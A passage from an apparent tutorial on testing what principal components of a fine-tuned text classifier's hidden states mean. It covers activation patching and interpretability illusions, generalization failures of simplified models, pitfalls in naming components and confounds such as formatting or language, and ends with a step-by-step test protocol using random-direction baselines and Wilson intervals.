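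A linear head avoids most of this trouble, because it has no unused pathways to activate and a change in z_k shifts each logit by the same amount in a reconstruction as in a real hidden state. Setting the other components to their means can still change which class wins, but the mean logits make that effect visible. A text generator's strange output might warn an analyst that something is wrong. When Srivastav steered Qwen strongly towards Chinese on 200 school science questions, every response contained Chinese and none contained a valid answer, so the breakdown was obvious. A classifier gives no such warning, because a three-class head assigns one of its three labels to any vector. This is another reason to apply the reconstruction directly before a linear head where possible.

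### Swapping scores between texts

A gentler test leaves a real hidden state in place and changes only one score. To give text B the component score of text A, compute

h_B + (z_A − z_B) v_k

where z_A and z_B are the two texts' scores on component k. If a payday loan complaint receives the score of a credit reporting complaint and its label changes, the model responds to that component in the presence of everything else in the text. Each score now has a value that occurs in some real text, although the combination may still be new. This is activation patching along a single direction.

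Makelov and colleagues found that such a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. In their simplest example, a network turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. They call the first value disconnected because the output ignores it, and the second dormant because it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 moves the score for x = 5 into the state for x = 1. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as though this direction stored the input. The output changes because the swap uses variation in the disconnected value to change the dormant one, which the network never does by itself.

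Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Each sentence introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and then described John giving something away. The model had to name the recipient, Mary. They trained two directions to control the answer by changing the apparent order of the names. One direction was inside a feed-forward module at layer 8, and the other was in the hidden state after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit lead of the correct name. A value above 100% means the wrong name took the lead on average.

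| What the swap changed | Feed-forward module | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All values at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the module, Makelov and colleagues found that most of the effect vanished once they removed the part of the direction that the module's output weights ignore, and that swapping all the module's values slightly strengthened the correct answer. They even found an effective direction after replacing the module's weights with random numbers. In the hidden state, the effect survived every check. They expect fewer illusions there, since everything computed earlier for that token has to pass through it.

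Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these results as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many values. Their main argument is that a direction everyone accepts also fails the check. In the small network, the third hidden value transmits the input. But removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap from 1 to 5 then produces only 1.8.

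That figure assumes the shortened direction is not rescaled. Rescaling it to length one makes the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5 again. But the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 would also pass the rescaled check, because the output weights respond to only one direction and both shortened vectors point along it. The small network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

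Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The swap in the module reduced the lead by 46.7% but changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that three parts with effects of this size would together change the name, so a shift in the logits matters even when the prediction stays the same. In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may work only for that pair.

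Principal components have some protection against this problem, because PCA doesn't search for directions that change the output. Let u be a dormant direction of length one, along which the hidden states have variance σ². The covariance matrix then limits the cosine between u and component k:

|u·v_k| ≤ σ/√λ_k

If the hidden states never vary along u, every component with nonzero variance is orthogonal to u. The small network has only one such component, (1, 0, 1)/√2, and its entry for the dormant value is zero. If the variance along u is 1% of the variance along a component, the cosine between them is at most 0.1, compared with 0.71 for the suspicious direction. This protection is weaker for late components with small eigenvalues, where rare classes often appear. An analyst who tries hundreds of components and reports only those that change the label also reintroduces some of the search.

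*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) measures how often the problem occurs. It plants hidden pathways in language models that are inactive on every test prompt, so the correct diagnosis is known. On a task about gender, 81–100% of the successful swaps along trained directions worked mainly through planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in individual units. Searching for a direction seems to lead to such pathways when they exist, but they seem to be rare in ordinary models, at least in a form detectable in individual units.

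### Does the result hold for other texts?

The claim that the model uses component 3 to recognise payday loans is about payday loan complaints in general, including kinds missing from the sample. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows how a simplified model can match the original on familiar data but diverge from it elsewhere.

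Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets, which requires attending to the matching opening bracket. They then reduced the vectors that attention compares to a few leading directions, computed with SVD from 1,000 training sequences.

With only four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on new sequences with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Even with eight directions, the simplified model failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. A simplified model can also overstate how well the original performs. Making attention focus entirely on its highest-scoring position, a change that uses no data,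 produced a model that did slightly better than the original on deep nesting.

They repeated the SVD test on models that predict the next character of computer code. Agreement with the original model was higher on Java, the training language, than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code, where simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. But there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, so new data doesn't always expose a difference.

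Friedman and colleagues think computing the directions from more varied texts might close some of the gap. This won't help with features that matter for unusual cases but account for little variance, because the leading directions will still leave them out. The models were small, and the experiments simplified attention rather than the input to a classification head, but the warning still applies to the keep-only test. Component 3 might be enough for complaints about high-street payday lenders but fail on complaints about a new loan app, which the full model recognises through other components. Testing on held-out complaints from the same month wouldn't reveal this failure.

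### Does the component have a meaning people can name?

Researchers usually name a component by reading the texts with the highest and lowest scores and looking for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how far such themes can be trusted. They ran BERT, without fine-tuning, on 624,712 sentences from four collections and took the final hidden state of the classification token for each sentence. They then looked at the ten sentences with the highest values for each single coordinate or random direction they tested.

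The top sentences for coordinate 221 suggested a clear meaning in each collection of text, but the three meanings were unrelated. Its top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

Annotators who didn't know how the sentences were chosen found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from single coordinates (80%) and 27 of 33 sets from random directions (82%), but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences (14%). The patterns were therefore usually real similarities, but random directions produced them as readily as coordinates did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the far end of any direction tends to contain a cluster of related texts. Each collection also occupies its own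 region of the space, so the cluster at the far end differs between collections. Some of the patterns may have come from the annotators' imagination.

The best defence of naming is in the same paper. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent over five bands of a coordinate's values. For 1.9% of word-coordinate pairs, this happened in all four collections, whereas chance would produce almost none. Some directions are therefore consistently connected with particular words, but reading ten extreme sentences is a poor way to find them. A classifier fine-tuned on complaints alone may have more consistent directions than general BERT, though similar complaints will still form clusters.

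The detectors in *GPT-Sentinel* show what a better test looks like. The paper suggests, based on four extreme texts, that paragraph length and informativeness might matter. One text was a list of software tools and another was a sports article with long paragraphs, so these two also differed in topic, style and much else.

The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to put two line breaks between paragraphs, while the human texts used between two and six, and that ChatGPT preferred a different quotation mark. They trained the detectors on texts without these differences. The RoBERTa detector wrongly attributed 9.0% of the human test texts to ChatGPT, and 21.6% when the same texts had their original formatting. The wording was unchanged, so formatting must have affected the predictions. An analyst could test a single component the same way, by reformatting texts and checking whether their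 scores change.

"Human or machine" would also be the wrong name for the difference between the two clusters, although it is the obvious one. The RoBERTa detector missed 89.6% of the texts written by GPT-2, an older model, and the T5 detector missed 96.7%. The detectors had learned something much narrower than machine authorship. They were trained on web pages and ChatGPT's rephrasings of them, so any feature that distinguished the rephrasings from the originals was enough to classify them.

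In *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning*, Jung and van der Plas (2024) deliberately created such a confusion. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to predict the star ratings of reviews in six languages. In the skewed version of the data, one-star reviews made up 33.3% of the German, English and Chinese texts but only 6.6% of the French, Spanish and Japanese ones. Five-star reviews had the opposite pattern. Every rating and every language was equally common overall, so overall class counts would not have revealed the imbalance. A second task, judging whether one sentence implies another, had a similar skew between English and French.

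They then trained a separate classifier to identify the language from the hidden state of the classification token. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time for the reviews and 50% for the sentence pairs.

| Fine-tuning data | Reviews: rating correct | Reviews: language identified | Sentence pairs: label correct | Sentence pairs: language identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced within each language | 58.0% | 61.3% | 81.0% | 61.5% |
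| Skewed | 55.6% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| Skewed, with weights per language | 56.9% | 70.9% | 79.5% | 58.5% |

The skewed data made language much easier to identify and the predictions slightly worse. On a test set with equal ratings in every language, the model gave one star to 27.3% of the German, English and Chinese reviews and 13.9% of the others. The model had evidently learned to treat language as a clue to the rating. The last row shows a partial remedy, which gives each training text the weight

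n_l / (C × n_cl)

where n_l is the number of texts in language l, n_cl is the number of those with label c, and C is the number of labels.

In the skewed model, a component that helps to predict one star could partly represent language. Its highest-scoring reviews would mostly be complaints about bad products, so an analyst might confidently name it "dissatisfaction". The same could happen with payday loans if most payday loan complaints in the training data were in Spanish. An analyst can check this by classifying complaints with component 3 alone, then measuring the recall for payday loans in each language and how often Spanish credit reporting complaints are labelled as payday loans. If the component finds few English payday loan complaints and mislabels many Spanish credit reporting ones, it mainly represents language.

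Even then, the model does use component 3 to predict payday loans, and only the name is wrong. We can trust a name more if it leads to successful predictions, for example if someone who knows only the name can tell which new texts will have high scores, or if editing the named feature changes the score while similar edits to other features don't.

### A test protocol

The following steps test the claims separately, for a component k and a class c:

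1. **Separate the data.** Fine-tune the classifier and fit PCA on training texts, choose k on validation texts, and calculate the results on test texts that played no part in either. Add a second test set from a later period or another source. Choosing k on the test texts would be misleading: if each of 20 useless components has a 5% chance of looking good, the chance that at least one does is 64%.
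2. **Keep only component k.** Report the recall for class c, the share of other texts that receive the same label, and the prediction from the mean alone. Break down the results by attributes that might be confused with the class, such as language, length and source.
3. **Compare with random directions of matched variance.** Draw a random direction u of length one and use the reconstruction μ + √(λ_k/uᵀSu) (u·(h − μ)) u. The square root gives the random scores the same variance as component k. Without it, a random direction would usually move the hidden state much less than a leading component and could fail for that reason alone. If component k beats all of 99 random directions, the chance of this happening by luck is about 1%.
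4. **Remove component k.** Record the changes in the margins of class c as well as the labels gained and lost. Repeat the test with groups of components to look for redundancy.
5. **Swap scores between texts.** Give texts of class c the scores of texts from a rival class, and the reverse. As a control, swap scores between texts of the same class, which should change far fewer labels.
6. **Repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds.** Match the components between runs before comparing them, and report every run alongside the average.
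7. **Give an interval for every recall.** For rare classes, this may be the most sobering step.

A standard choice is the Wilson interval. For a recall r on n texts it is

(r + t²/2n ± t√(r(1 − r)/n + t²/4n²)) / (1 + t²/n)

with t = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If component k alone finds 15 of 30 payday loan complaints, its recall is 0.5, with an interval from about 0.33 to 0.67. A second component with a recall of 0.6 on the same texts may be no better. With 300 complaints, the interval for a recall of 0.5 would narrow to between 0.44 and 0.56.

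Testing five training runs on the same 30 complaints shows how much the result varies between runs. It isn't equivalent to testing on 150 independent texts, because anything unusual about those complaints affects all five results.

Comparisons on the same texts can be more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because they depend only on the texts whose result changes. Suppose that removing component k makes the model mislabel eight payday loan complaints it had labelled correctly and correctly label one it had missed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Even 30 complaints can therefore provide some evidence that the model depends on the component.
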